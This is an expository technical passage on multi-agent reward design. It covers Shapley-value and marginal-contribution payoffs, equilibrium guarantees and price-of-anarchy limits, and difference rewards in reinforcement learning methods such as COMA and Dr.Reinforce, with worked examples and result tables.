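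### The Shapley value as a payoff rule

Sometimes agents have no private costs and the designer only needs a balanced way to divide the value of each site. The Shapley value does this by imagining that the agents arrive one at a time. Each receives what it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. If $S$ is the set of agents at a site and $W(S)$ is the value they produce there, agent $i$ receives

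$$\text{Sh}_i(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,\big(|S|-|T|-1\big)!}{|S|!}\,\big[W(T \cup \{i\}) - W(T)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in $T$ arrive before agent $i$. In any order, the agents' contributions sum to $W(S)$, so their average contributions do too.

When two agents are at site A, which is worth 10, the first in the order adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each receives 5. An agent alone at a site receives the site's full value. The Shapley value therefore gives the same payoffs as equal sharing here, and the only equilibrium again has both agents at A, where $G$ is 10 instead of 14. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman note in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) that the two rules agree whenever a site's value depends only on how many agents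 are there.

The rules differ when it matters who is there, as in Marden and Wierman's example of two agents who never settle under equal sharing. For that example, the table gives the payoffs of agents 1 and 2, in that order:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site | First site | 4 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 6 |
| First site | Second site | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 7 |
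| Second site | First site | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 9 |
| Second site | Second site | 7 and 3 | 9 and 5 | 10 |

With the Shapley value, the agents no longer keep switching sites. Their only equilibrium has agent 1 at the second site and agent 2 at the first, for a total of 9. They miss the optimum because agent 2 receives 4 alone at the first site and would receive only 3 for joining agent 1 at the second. Marginal contributions give agent 2 the full 5 it adds at the second site, so the optimum becomes the only equilibrium. But the payoffs at the optimum add up to 14, while the agents produce only 10.

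### Why the Shapley value always has an equilibrium

We can split the value of any group into "dividends", which measure what each subgroup adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. At the second site, agent 1 alone has a dividend of 5 and agent 2 alone has a dividend of 1. The pair has a dividend of $10 - 5 - 1 = 4$, because it produces 4 more than the agents would separately. In general, the dividend of a group $S$ is

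$$d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, W(T).$$

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members, so agent 1 receives $5 + 2 = 7$. The marginal contribution gives every member the whole dividend, so agent 1 receives $5 + 4 = 9$. At site A, the pair's dividend is −10 because the second agent adds nothing. Agent 1's Shapley value is therefore $10 - 5 = 5$, and its marginal contribution is $10 - 10 = 0$.

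These dividends also give a potential function. For each site, take the group of agents there and add up $d(S)/|S|$ over all its non-empty subgroups, then sum over the sites:

$$\Phi(z) = \sum_{r}\ \sum_{S \subseteq \{\text{agents at } r\}} \frac{d_r(S)}{|S|}.$$

If agent $i$ leaves a site, $\Phi$ loses the terms for subgroups that contain $i$, which add up to the agent's Shapley value at that site. Joining a site adds the corresponding terms, so any move changes the agent's payoff and $\Phi$ by the same amount. $\Phi$ is therefore an exact potential, and an equilibrium always exists. With both agents at site A, $\Phi$ is $10 + 10 - 5 = 15$, which is the potential that kept equal-sharing agents together there under log-linear learning.

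### What balance costs

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the Shapley value for dividing credit for good works, because the contributors' counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total value produced. This is a sensible way to divide credit, but agents who maximise their own Shapley value may not maximise the total, as the agents at A and B show.

The two rules need similar information about who is present. An agent has to know which others chose its sites and how the sites' values depend on them. They differ greatly in the work required:

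| | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs add up to $G$ | Always | Only in special cases |
| Values of $W$ needed for one agent among 20 at a site | About a million | 2 |
| The optimum is an equilibrium | Not always | Always |
| Worst equilibrium with diminishing returns | At least half the optimum | At least half the optimum |

With 30 agents at a site, the count rises from a million to a billion. Special structure can greatly reduce the work, for example when the value produced depends only on the number of agents. Otherwise the designer can estimate the Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which agents could join. But Gopalakrishnan warns that an approximation may not itself be a Shapley value, in which case the game may only be close to a potential game and its equilibria only approximate.

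### No balanced local rule can protect the optimum

In *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, Marden and Wierman (2009) proved that no other way of dividing each site's value can be balanced and still make the optimum an equilibrium. The precise version, in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (Marden and Wierman, 2013), covers rules that are local, scalable and balanced. A local rule divides a site's value using only information about that site and the agents there, not the other options those agents had. A scalable rule treats sites with the same value function in the same way, however many there are.

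An example with two agents shows why a local, budget-balanced rule can't guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. Suppose a site is worth 1 and a second agent there adds nothing. If both agents use it, their shares add up to 1, so at least one of them receives 1/2 or more. Suppose that agent can also choose an empty site worth 0.49, while the other agent has no alternative. The best total is 1.49, with each agent at its own site. But the agent with the choice prefers its share of the crowded site, so $G$ is only 1. The rule can't lower that share to prevent this, because a local rule doesn't take the empty site into account.

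Larger groups can fall further short of the best total. Suppose $n$ agents crowd onto the site worth 1. The agent with the smallest share has no alternative, and each of the others has a private site worth slightly less than its share. Together, the private sites are worth almost $(n-1)/n$ or more. If an agent's share never rises as others arrive, every agent goes to the crowded site whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is then worth 1, while the best total approaches or exceeds $2 - 1/n$. With ten agents, the equilibrium is worth about 53% of the optimum or less, and this ratio approaches one half as the group grows.

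Gopalakrishnan states that every local, balanced rule that guarantees an equilibrium in all problems with submodular objectives has a price of stability of at most 1/2 for those problems. The Shapley value's price of stability and price of anarchy are both exactly 1/2. So with balanced payoffs, a learning rule that finds the best equilibrium, as log-linear learning does with the WLU, gives no better guarantee than one that stops at the worst.

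The designer can avoid the limit by giving up locality, for example by dividing $G$ equally among all the agents.

By contrast, *Optimal Utility Design in Convex Distributed Welfare Games* (2018) finds that when returns increase, the Shapley value is the only rule that makes the worst equilibrium as good as possible and, subject to that, the best equilibrium as good as possible. There is still a trade-off, because achieving the best possible price of anarchy limits how good the price of stability can be, and vice versa.

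### Which rules always have an equilibrium?

Dropping the balance requirement widens the choice of local rules less than one might expect. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman fixed the sites' value functions and required a pure equilibrium in every game that uses them, whatever the number of sites and the combinations of sites the agents can choose. They proved that the payoffs must then be generalised weighted Shapley values of some "ground" function $W'$, which may differ from the true value $W$.

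"Weighted" means that a group's members can divide its dividend in fixed proportions instead of equally. "Generalised" means that agents can also belong to priority classes, with only the highest class present in a group sharing its dividend. The ground function is the total that the rule pays out, $W'(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f(i,S)$, where $f(i,S)$ is agent $i$'s payoff. If the payoffs must balance, $W'$ has to equal $W$, so the designer can choose only the weights and the priorities.

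Earlier work had proved this for balanced rules and one especially difficult value function. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended it to any value functions and to rules that aren't balanced. Their proof builds a series of games, each of which has no equilibrium if the rule breaks a certain condition.

A small game shows why the priorities have to be consistent. Each pair among three agents shares a site worth 2, and if both agents choose it, the one with priority receives the full value. Agent 1 has priority over agent 2, agent 2 over agent 3, and agent 3 over agent 1. Each agent can choose either both of its shared sites or a private site worth 3.

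An agent that takes its shared sites always gets 2 from the site where it has priority. It gets another 2 from the other site, for a total of 4, only if its rival there has gone private. It prefers its shared sites only in that case. In a pure equilibrium, the agents would therefore have to alternate between shared and private around the circle, which three agents can't do, so no pure equilibrium exists. A consistent ranking of the three agents would restore one.

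In the theorem's second form, the same rules are weighted marginal contributions to another ground function, $W''$. In the unweighted case, we get $W''$ by dividing each dividend of $W'$ by the size of its group. For site A, the dividends 10, 10 and −10 become 10, 10 and −5, so $W''$ is 10 with one agent and 15 with two. Agents who share the site equally therefore behave as if each received its marginal contribution and the second agent added 5.

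The payoffs with the best worst-case result for coverage are also marginal contributions, but to an invented function. When a second agent joins a site, this function rises from 1 to 1.418 times the site's value, and the agent receives the difference, 0.418 of the value. In effect, a designer who wants an equilibrium in every game always gives agents their marginal contributions to some objective, and chooses only the objective.

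This form makes payoffs much easier to compute, since each needs only two values of $W''$, but it makes it harder to see whether they balance. A designer who wants the payoffs to distribute a particular $W'$ must first convert it to $W''$. This conversion is done only once, but it can take exponentially many calculations. If the payoffs don't need to balance, the weights don't affect the equilibria. Gopalakrishnan points out that, for a given $W''$, an agent's weight just multiplies its payoff by a positive number, which doesn't change its preferences.

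All these rules produce potential games or a slight variation on them, so a designer who wants an equilibrium guaranteed in every game gains nothing by looking outside that class. But that is a strong requirement. For example, if each agent can choose only one site, some coverage problems have other balanced rules that guarantee an equilibrium. When Gopalakrishnan wrote in 2013, nobody had worked out which restrictions on the agents' choices make the theorem fail.

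### Adding a state

Marden and Wierman showed that both limits, the loss of the optimum and the need to compute Shapley values, disappear if payoffs can depend on a state. The state is an extra variable, such as a record of past choices, that changes as the agents act.

A state can help, such as the order of a queue at each site. Suppose each agent chooses one site, returns diminish as more agents join a site, and newcomers go to the back of the queue. Each agent receives the value it adds to what the agents ahead of it produce. These payoffs always sum to the site's value, so the budget balances, and computing each one requires only two values of $W$.

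Suppose agent 1 is at site A, worth 10, and agent 2 is at site B, worth 4. If agent 2 moved to A, it would queue behind agent 1 and receive nothing, so it stays at B. The optimum is now stable. More generally, an agent that moves receives exactly what it adds to the new site and gives up at least what the old site loses. Any move that raises the mover's payoff therefore raises $G$.

But some moves that would raise $G$ don't raise the moving agent's own payoff. Suppose both agents are at A with agent 1 in front, and only agent 1 can cover B. Agent 1 receives 10 at A and would receive only 4 at B, so it stays, and $G$ remains at 10 when it could be 14. Reversing the queue solves this, because agent 1 then receives nothing at A and moves to B. If the sites occasionally reshuffle their queues and the agents move one at a time, the agents can settle only at equilibria of the WLU, and the payoffs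 stay balanced throughout.

This works only if agents respond to their present payoff. An agent's payoff averaged over all orders of the queue is its Shapley value. If agent 2 looked ahead, it would compare an average of 5 at A with 4 at B, and the crowding would return. A designer can build machines that don't look ahead, but people, who are more likely to need balanced payoffs, may well look ahead.

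Li and Marden instead use a state to let agents optimise an objective that depends on agents they can't observe. In their framework, an equilibrium is a state and a joint action such that no agent can do better by changing its own action in that state, and the joint action leaves the state unchanged. Each agent controls a number, and the designer wants to minimise a smooth, convex function of all the numbers.

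The state contains every agent's number and every agent's estimates of all the numbers. Agents can change their own numbers and pass parts of their estimates to their neighbours. For each number, the rules keep the sum of the $n$ agents' estimates equal to $n$ times the true value. With three agents, for example, if agent 1 raises its number by 2, its own estimate of that number rises by 6. Agent 1 can then pass 2 to each of the others, directly or through a neighbour, until all three estimates are correct.

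Each agent's cost has one part that represents the objective, calculated from estimates, and another that penalises disagreement between estimates. Li and Marden prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the optimal solutions, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1. They also prove that agents can reach an equilibrium by gradually adjusting their actions to lower their own costs.

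With a hundred agents, this method needs 10,000 estimates, which the agents have to keep exchanging with their neighbours. The guarantee holds only if the objective is convex and the variables can change continuously, so it doesn't cover a choice between separate sites like A and B.

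## Difference rewards in reinforcement learning

A difference reward is a difference utility used as a reinforcement learner's reward. In a task with many steps, the designer must decide whether to compare outcomes at each step or over the whole task, and the wrong choice can lead agents to act in ways that lower $G$.

### One step or the whole episode

An episode is one run of the task. At each step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, such as the positions of some rovers and of the rocks they haven't yet collected. The agents choose a joint action $a_t$, the group earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the system moves to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and $G$ is the expected return. (Many designers give later rewards less weight, but we can ignore that here.)

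The usual difference reward clamps the agent's present action to a default $c_i$:

$$D_i(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) - r\big(s_t, (c_i, a_{-i,t})\big).$$

In a one-step episode, this is the WLU. In a longer episode, an agent that maximises the sum of its $D_i$ may not maximise $G$, because each $D_i$ uses the actual state $s_t$, which depends partly on the agent's earlier actions.

Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert give an example of the problem in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. We can lay the example out as a row of six squares, with agent 1 on square 1, agent 2 on square 4, a token worth 10 on square 3 and a token worth 5 on square 6. The agents have two steps, and whoever reaches a token first collects it. Agent 1 moves right twice. Agent 2 can go left and take the 10 just before agent 1 arrives, or go right twice and take the 5.

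| Agent 2's plan | $G$ | Sum of $D_i$ using actual states | Return minus return without agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Right twice | 15 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

Step-by-step subtraction leads agent 2 to go left, which lowers the group's reward by 5. The large token is gone by step 2, so removing agent 2's second action changes nothing, and agent 2 is never penalized for taking a token that agent 1 was about to collect. The last column removes agent 2 from the whole episode and gives the right answer. Tumer and colleagues still give this reward one step at a time. If agent 2 goes left, it receives 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, when agent 1 would have collected the token.

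The difference comes from the effect set. Agent 2's first action determines whether the large token is still there at step 2, so the designer has to clamp the token's presence too. Agent 1's path can stay as it was, because each agent sees only its own position and can't react to the other during the episode.

### Collecting tokens with up to 100 rovers

Tumer and colleagues tested this design on a simplified version of planetary rovers collecting rocks, in which agents moved around a grid collecting tokens worth between 0 and 1 each. One version had 10 agents on a grid of 100 squares, with 10 steps per episode. Another had 100 agents on 1,024 squares, with 32 steps per episode. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and trained for up to 1,000 episodes.

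In groups of 10, agents rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all chased the same valuable tokens. Agents with the team payoff improved slowly after an early drop. Agents with the WLU or the AU performed almost optimally. The team payoff worked acceptably in very small groups, but did much worse than the WLU as the group grew to 100 agents.

The AU did no better than the WLU here, although in theory it is easier to learn from. An agent that chooses among four directions at each of ten steps has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible sequences of moves. That is too many to average over, so Tumer and colleagues averaged over only the four directions of the latest move.

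### Why the subtracted term doesn't change the average update

Newer methods mostly use policy gradients. A policy $\pi_i(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ when the agent has observed $h$, and depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a \mid h) \times \text{return}.$$

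The first factor, called the score, is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The average update over many episodes points in the direction that raises $G$ fastest.

Now subtract a term $b$, called a baseline, from the return. This changes the average update by minus the average of the score times $b$. If $b$ doesn't depend on the agent's own action, that average is zero:

1. Averaging over the agent's actions gives $\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a \mid h)\; b$.
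2. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and $b$ is the same for every action, this equals $b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)$.
3. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has a gradient of zero.

The baseline $b$ may depend on the state and on what the other agents do at the same time, provided that agents choose independently given what they have observed. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a slightly stronger version, which only requires the average of $b$ to be the same whichever action the agent takes.

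The two-site example, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, shows what the baseline does change. Both agents are currently equally likely to choose either site. If agent 2 goes to A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $\theta = 0$ and its score (the derivative of the log-probability of its choice with respect to $\theta$) is 1/2 at A and −1/2 at B.

| Learning signal | Average update | Variance of the update |
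|---|---|---|
| Team payoff | 0.75 | 31.19 |
| Team payoff minus its average, 10.5 | 0.75 | 3.63 |
| WLU, clamp to absent | 0.75 | 6.69 |
| AU | 0.75 | 3.06 |

All four signals push agent 2 towards A at the same average rate. They differ only in how noisy they are, and therefore in how fast the agent can learn from them.

Most of the team payoff's noise here comes from its high level, since a payoff of about 10 produces a large update whether or not the action was good. Subtracting a constant removes most of that noise and even does better than the WLU. A fair test of a difference reward should therefore compare it with a team payoff that has an ordinary baseline. But a constant can't remove the effects of other agents. If $G$ also included the output of a distant group, which varied around zero with a variance of 1,000, the variance in the first two rows would rise by 250, while the last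 two rows would stay the same.

The AU is the best baseline here only because agent 2 chooses both sites equally often. Ben-Gal and Tong's general formula weights each action by its probability times the squared size of its score. With two actions, each action's weight equals the other's probability, so if agent 2 chose A 90% of the time, the best baseline would give A a weight of only 10%. Rare actions have larger scores, so noise in their payoffs affects the gradient estimate more.

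The identity fails if the subtracted term changes, on average, with the agent's action. This can happen through later states, as with the tokens, or because the designer estimates the term with a model that takes the agent's action as an input. A bad estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's action affects only the noise. The identity applies only to the subtracted term, so if the designer also replaces the actual return with an estimate, errors in that estimate can push the agent in the wrong direction.

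### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning with a method called COMA. It trains a neural network, the critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies. Each agent learns from

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a', a_{-i})\big).$$

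This is an aristocrat utility with $Q$ in place of $G$. Since $Q$ already includes the later effects of an action, only the present action needs to be replaced. In the token example, suppose agent 2 first moves left or right with equal probability, and always moves right at the second step. $Q$ is 10 for going left and 15 for going right, so agent 2 receives −2.5 for left and 2.5 for right.

The AU's weights still change as the agent learns, but this doesn't harm a policy-gradient learner because the baseline adds zero to the average update for any weights. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 textbook-style overview, describes the baseline and the single shared critic as COMA's main contributions and traces the comparison back to difference rewards.

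The critic uses information about the whole system but is needed only during training, after which each agent acts on its own observations. With five agents and ten actions each, a critic with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs, so it needs only ten outputs, one for each action of the agent being evaluated.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit and can see only as far as it can shoot. The opponent was the game's built-in program. These are the average percentages of battles won at the end of training, over 35 runs:

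| Battle | Independent critics (better of two versions) | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The middle two columns are the useful ones to compare, because both methods learn $Q$ with a shared critic and differ only in what they subtract. The counterfactual baseline adds 4 to 10 points, but the margins of error overlap in the first battle. In the last battle, a rule under which units advance and attack one enemy at a time beats every learner. The groups are very small, so the results are weak evidence about large groups, where other agents cause most of the noise.

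### Dr.Reinforce

A critic is hard to train because its targets include its own estimates of later values and shift whenever the policies change. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) proposed applying the subtraction to the reward instead in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes an aristocrat utility (AU) from the reward function at each step and replaces the return with the sum of these utilities over the rest of the episode. If the designer doesn't know the reward function, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict it, which is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets.

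They tested both versions on a 10-by-10 grid, with 10 runs per setting. In one task, rovers had to spread out over landmarks. In the other, predators had to stay close to a randomly moving prey. Agents using the exact reward function always learned good policies. Agents using the learned model did as well in the predator task and in the rover task with three agents, but did worse with larger teams of rovers. COMA did well with three rovers, but with five or eight predators it did worse than agents that learned independently from the team payoff.

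Castellini and colleagues measured the networks' errors to find out why. The subtraction uses a network's estimates for actions that agents rarely take, so the network has to be accurate well outside its usual training data. In the rover task, the reward model's errors on randomly chosen states and actions grew with the number of agents, while in the predator task they stayed low. COMA's critic had larger errors in the rover task, even on familiar states. In the predator task, it seemed to converge early to the values of a poor policy. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to COMA, because Castellini and colleagues chose every method's learning rates with three agents and kept them for the larger teams.

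They also claim to prove that Dr.Reinforce has the same average update as using the team payoff. The proof works for a single step but not when actions change later states, because it treats the whole sum of subtracted terms as fixed while averaging over the agent's present action. The later terms depend on states that this action may change.

In the token example, suppose again that agent 2's first move is left or right with equal probability. The immediate reward is 10 for left and 0 for right, with an average of 5, so the difference reward is 5 for left and −5 for right. At the second step, the difference reward is zero either way if agent 2 always moves right. The update therefore makes agent 2 more likely to move left first, even though the true return is 10 for left and 15 for right.

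The same result holds for any exact AU. An exact AU compares an action with the agent's own average, so its mean is zero in every state. Whatever the agent does now, its later difference rewards average zero, so on average it learns only from the immediate reward. Dr.Reinforce probably did well because its test tasks suit short-sighted agents. A rover gets more reward immediately when it moves closer to an uncovered landmark, as does a predator when it brings the prey into range. Subtracting only the current step's term from the full return would correct the average update but leave in the noise from later steps.

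COMA no longer seems to be the usual baseline. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, name MAPPO and QMIX as standard methods. They run MAPPO with the team payoff, while QMIX splits the team's value into values for individual agents. Their main experiments include MAPPO but not COMA.

### Difference rewards for submodular tasks

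Liu and colleagues study agents that repeatedly choose tasks with diminishing returns, such as sensors whose fields of view overlap. In each round, agent $i$ picks action $a$ with probability $x_{i,a}$, independently of the others. Let $F$ be the value of the chosen actions, and $f(x)$ its expected value. They prove that

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,a}} = E\big[F(A_{-i} \cup \{(i,a)\}) - F(A_{-i})\big],$$

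where $A_{-i}$ is the set of actions that the other agents happen to choose. In words, the gradient of the expected value is the agent's expected marginal contribution.

This follows because $f$ is the average of the group's expected payoffs for each action agent $i$ might take, including doing nothing, weighted by the probability of each action. Raising $x_{i,a}$ shifts probability from doing nothing to doing $a$, so $f$ changes at a rate equal to the expected payoff when $i$ does $a$ minus the expected payoff when $i$ does nothing. In the two-site example, if agent 1 is equally likely to be at either site, agent 2's derivatives are 5 for A and 2 for B, which equal its average WLU at each site.

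An older way to smooth out such problems includes each agent-action pair independently. If an agent takes each of two actions with probability 1/2, this method gives it both actions a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues' function avoids this because it is the expected value of what the agents actually do.

They then prove a guarantee for a method that adjusts the probabilities directly. For any two settings $x$ and $y$ of the probabilities, a monotone submodular $F$ satisfies

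$$\tfrac12 f(y) - f(x) \le \tfrac12\, \nabla f(x) \cdot (y - x).$$

If no small change to $x$ can raise $f$, the right-hand side is at most zero for every $y$, so $f(x)$ is at least half the optimum. The same factor holds for the worst equilibrium under the WLU. When the agents follow noisy estimates of the gradient for $K$ steps, their average value is at least half the optimum, minus an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the problem changes slowly from round to round, the agents can still track the changes.

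The guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks that Liu and colleagues use in most of their experiments. It also concerns only the best choice within each round, given the current state, so agents could satisfy it and still miss a move that helps only later. For longer tasks, Liu and colleagues add up marginal contributions at the actual states, as in the misleading column of the token table. They call this sum a "surrogate" and don't claim that it gives the exact gradient.

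The surrogate is safer in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments than it was with the tokens. Up to five agents move around a 30-by-30 grid, and the group earns the value of all the squares they cover. Covering a square doesn't use it up, so an agent's earlier moves can affect the subtracted terms only by changing how the other agents move. The researchers trained the agents in fixed teams, then ran them for 2,000 steps while agents joined and left. Coverage stayed high.

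In the other experiment, agents followed moving targets over an area of 100 by 100 metres. Each agent could see 10 metres, communicate over 25 metres and choose among 12 steering actions. Over 2,500 steps, the agents did about as well as a central planner that assigned them greedily one at a time. Policies trained with at most 12 agents and 12 targets also worked with up to 48 of each. When Liu and colleagues replaced the difference reward with the team payoff and kept the same type of network, the agents did worse, which is good evidence that the subtraction itself helped.

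### When the group is rewarded for only one output

In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments on maths problems, only the answer a router picked earned a reward. They call this filtered feedback. Their theory also covers other mechanisms that turn several agents' outputs into one result.

Rewards alone can't show what an agent contributed. To prove this, Ben-Gal and Tong compare two systems. In both, two agents independently output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward equals the output that the mechanism passes on.

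- In the first system, the mechanism always passes on agent 1's output.
- In the second system, it always passes on agent 2's output.

In both systems the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In the first, agent 1's output moves the expected reward up or down by 1/2, while in the second it has no effect. Any method that uses only the rewards must give agent 1 the same credit in both systems, so it is wrong in at least one.

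A record that pairs each reward with the agents' outputs is enough to distinguish the two systems, because the reward always matches agent 1's output in the first system but only half the time in the second. This pairing also lets agents learn from the team payoff, since each update multiplies the reward by the score of the agent's own action.

A tempting shortcut is to give the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. These are the average payoffs to agent 1:

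| Correct answers | Team payoff | Reward only if picked | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, but the winner-take-all rule still gives it 0.8, which agent 2 would have earned without it. The agents' shares add up to the full reward, as under equal sharing, and cause a similar problem. If the router responds to the answers, agents learn to get picked, even in place of a better answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the resulting bias equals the effect of the agent's learning on the rewards it takes from others, and that it vanishes if the router ignores the answers.

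The marginal contribution doesn't have this bias, but calculating it requires the value of answers that the router didn't pick, which nobody graded. Ben-Gal and Tong first predict each answer's reward with a model, then correct the prediction for the picked answer, dividing the correction by the probability of picking it. The resulting estimate is right on average, but an answer with a 2% chance of being picked gets its correction multiplied by 50. With three agents, updates based on these estimates were 1.9 times as noisy as those based on the team payoff early in training, and 15.4 times as noisy later, when the router had become confident. Updates based on the exact contributions would have been less than half as noisy as those based on the team payoff.

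The solution was to drop the division from the subtracted term. This biases the estimate of the agent's contribution but not the average update, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. The noise fell to 0.73 times that of the team payoff, but this didn't help in training. Over seven runs with three agents, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the less noisy signal and by 4.6 points with the team payoff, a difference well within random variation.

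With nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong used a router that picked at random, which kept every selection probability at 1/9. They went back to the version with the division, which was quieter under this router. Each team contained identical copies of the same agent that learned from different signals but shared the same problems and rewards, so luck affected the copies equally. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of copies that ended more than 5 points below their starting accuracy in brackets:

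| Learning rate | Team payoff | Reward only if picked | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |

At the three lower rates, the copy with the marginal contribution beat the copy with the team payoff in 24 of 30 comparisons. All three signals produce the same average update under this router, so the large differences come from noise alone. A noisy signal can therefore ruin an agent as well as slow its learning.

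The marginal contribution beat the winner-take-all rule in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. The random router favours the winner-take-all rule by removing its bias, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule would do with a router that evaluates the answers. The results also depend on using the plain policy-gradient update. Under GRPO, a popular training method that rescales each group of rewards by its spread, the marginal contribution was nearly twice as noisy as the team payoff, although it was designed to be less noisy.

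### Ways to obtain the counterfactual

The most direct way to get the subtracted term is to run the system again without the agent's action. With 100 rovers and 32 steps, doing this for each agent at each step would take 3,200 re-runs per episode. This method also requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state. Foerster and colleagues point out that neither StarCraft nor the real world allows this.

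The alternatives trade this cost for different kinds of error:

| Method | Extra work | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the system | A run for each agent, or for each agent at each step | Chance events in the re-run |
| Use a known reward function | One evaluation per agent and step for a clamp, or one per possible action for the AU | Misses later effects |
| Learn a reward model | The same evaluations, plus training the model | Misses later effects, and may be wrong about rare actions |
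| Learn a value function | One pass through the critic per agent and step, plus training it | Errors affect both terms, so they can bias learning |
| Learn a local model for each agent | One small model per agent | Leaves in noise from the other agents |
| Reweight past records | No extra runs | Very noisy when some outcomes are rare |

For comparison, Castellini and colleagues adapted the local models from earlier work by Colby and colleagues. Each agent learns to predict the reward from the state and its own action, then subtracts the prediction for its default action. This takes little computation, but the subtracted term no longer depends on the other agents' current actions, so it works like an ordinary baseline. Dr.ReinforceR outperformed this method in both tasks.

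When the dynamics are simple enough, Wolpert and Lawson's shortcut calculates the clamped outcome from the observed one, so it needs no re-runs or learned models.

Designers can also combine methods by using an estimate that takes few resources everywhere and checking some cases exactly. Ben-Gal and Tong derive that the chance of checking a case should be proportional to the size of the agent's score times the typical gap between the estimate and an exact evaluation, divided by the square root of the resources the check takes. On recorded answers, with a budget for a quarter of the possible checks, this rule cut the error to 24% of what evenly spread checks gave, even after counting the resources used in a trial round to find where the estimates were poor. They didn't use the rule in training.

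## Agents that duplicate or depend on one another

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the group, and two agents can each work on it or rest. In one version either agent can finish the task alone, so if both work they duplicate each other. In the other version the task needs both. With clamping to "absent", the WLUs of agents 1 and 2 are:

| Who works | $G$, one is enough | WLUs, one is enough | $G$, both needed | WLUs, both needed |
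|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Agent 1 only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

The bottom row doesn't share out credit correctly in either version. The agents produce 1 together, but their payoffs add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other.

The same numbers are correct as incentives. Suppose agent 1 could leave for another job worth $x$ to the group. If agent 2 can finish the task alone, agent 1 should leave for any $x$ above 0. If the task needs both agents, agent 1 should leave only if $x$ is above 1. An agent with the WLU leaves when $x$ exceeds its present payoff, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The only danger is that two duplicates might both leave at once, a familiar problem when agents move simultaneously.

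The incentive fails in the top row of the joint task. If either agent rests, the other earns nothing whether it works or not. Having nothing to learn from is a greater problem here than for duplicates, because agents in the joint task earn zero when $G$ is at its lowest, while duplicates earn zero when $G$ is already as high as it can be and learning hardly matters.

No factored payoff can fix this, because such a payoff has to stay the same whenever $G$ does. A designer who wants to reward the first agent to turn up has to give up factoredness, at least at that point.

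### How rarely the signal comes

If agent 2 works with probability $p$, then agent 1's average WLU for working on the joint task is $p$. If the task needs $m$ agents and only $m$ are available, the average is $p^{m-1}$. When $p = 0.1$, this average is 0.1 for two agents and 0.00001 for six.

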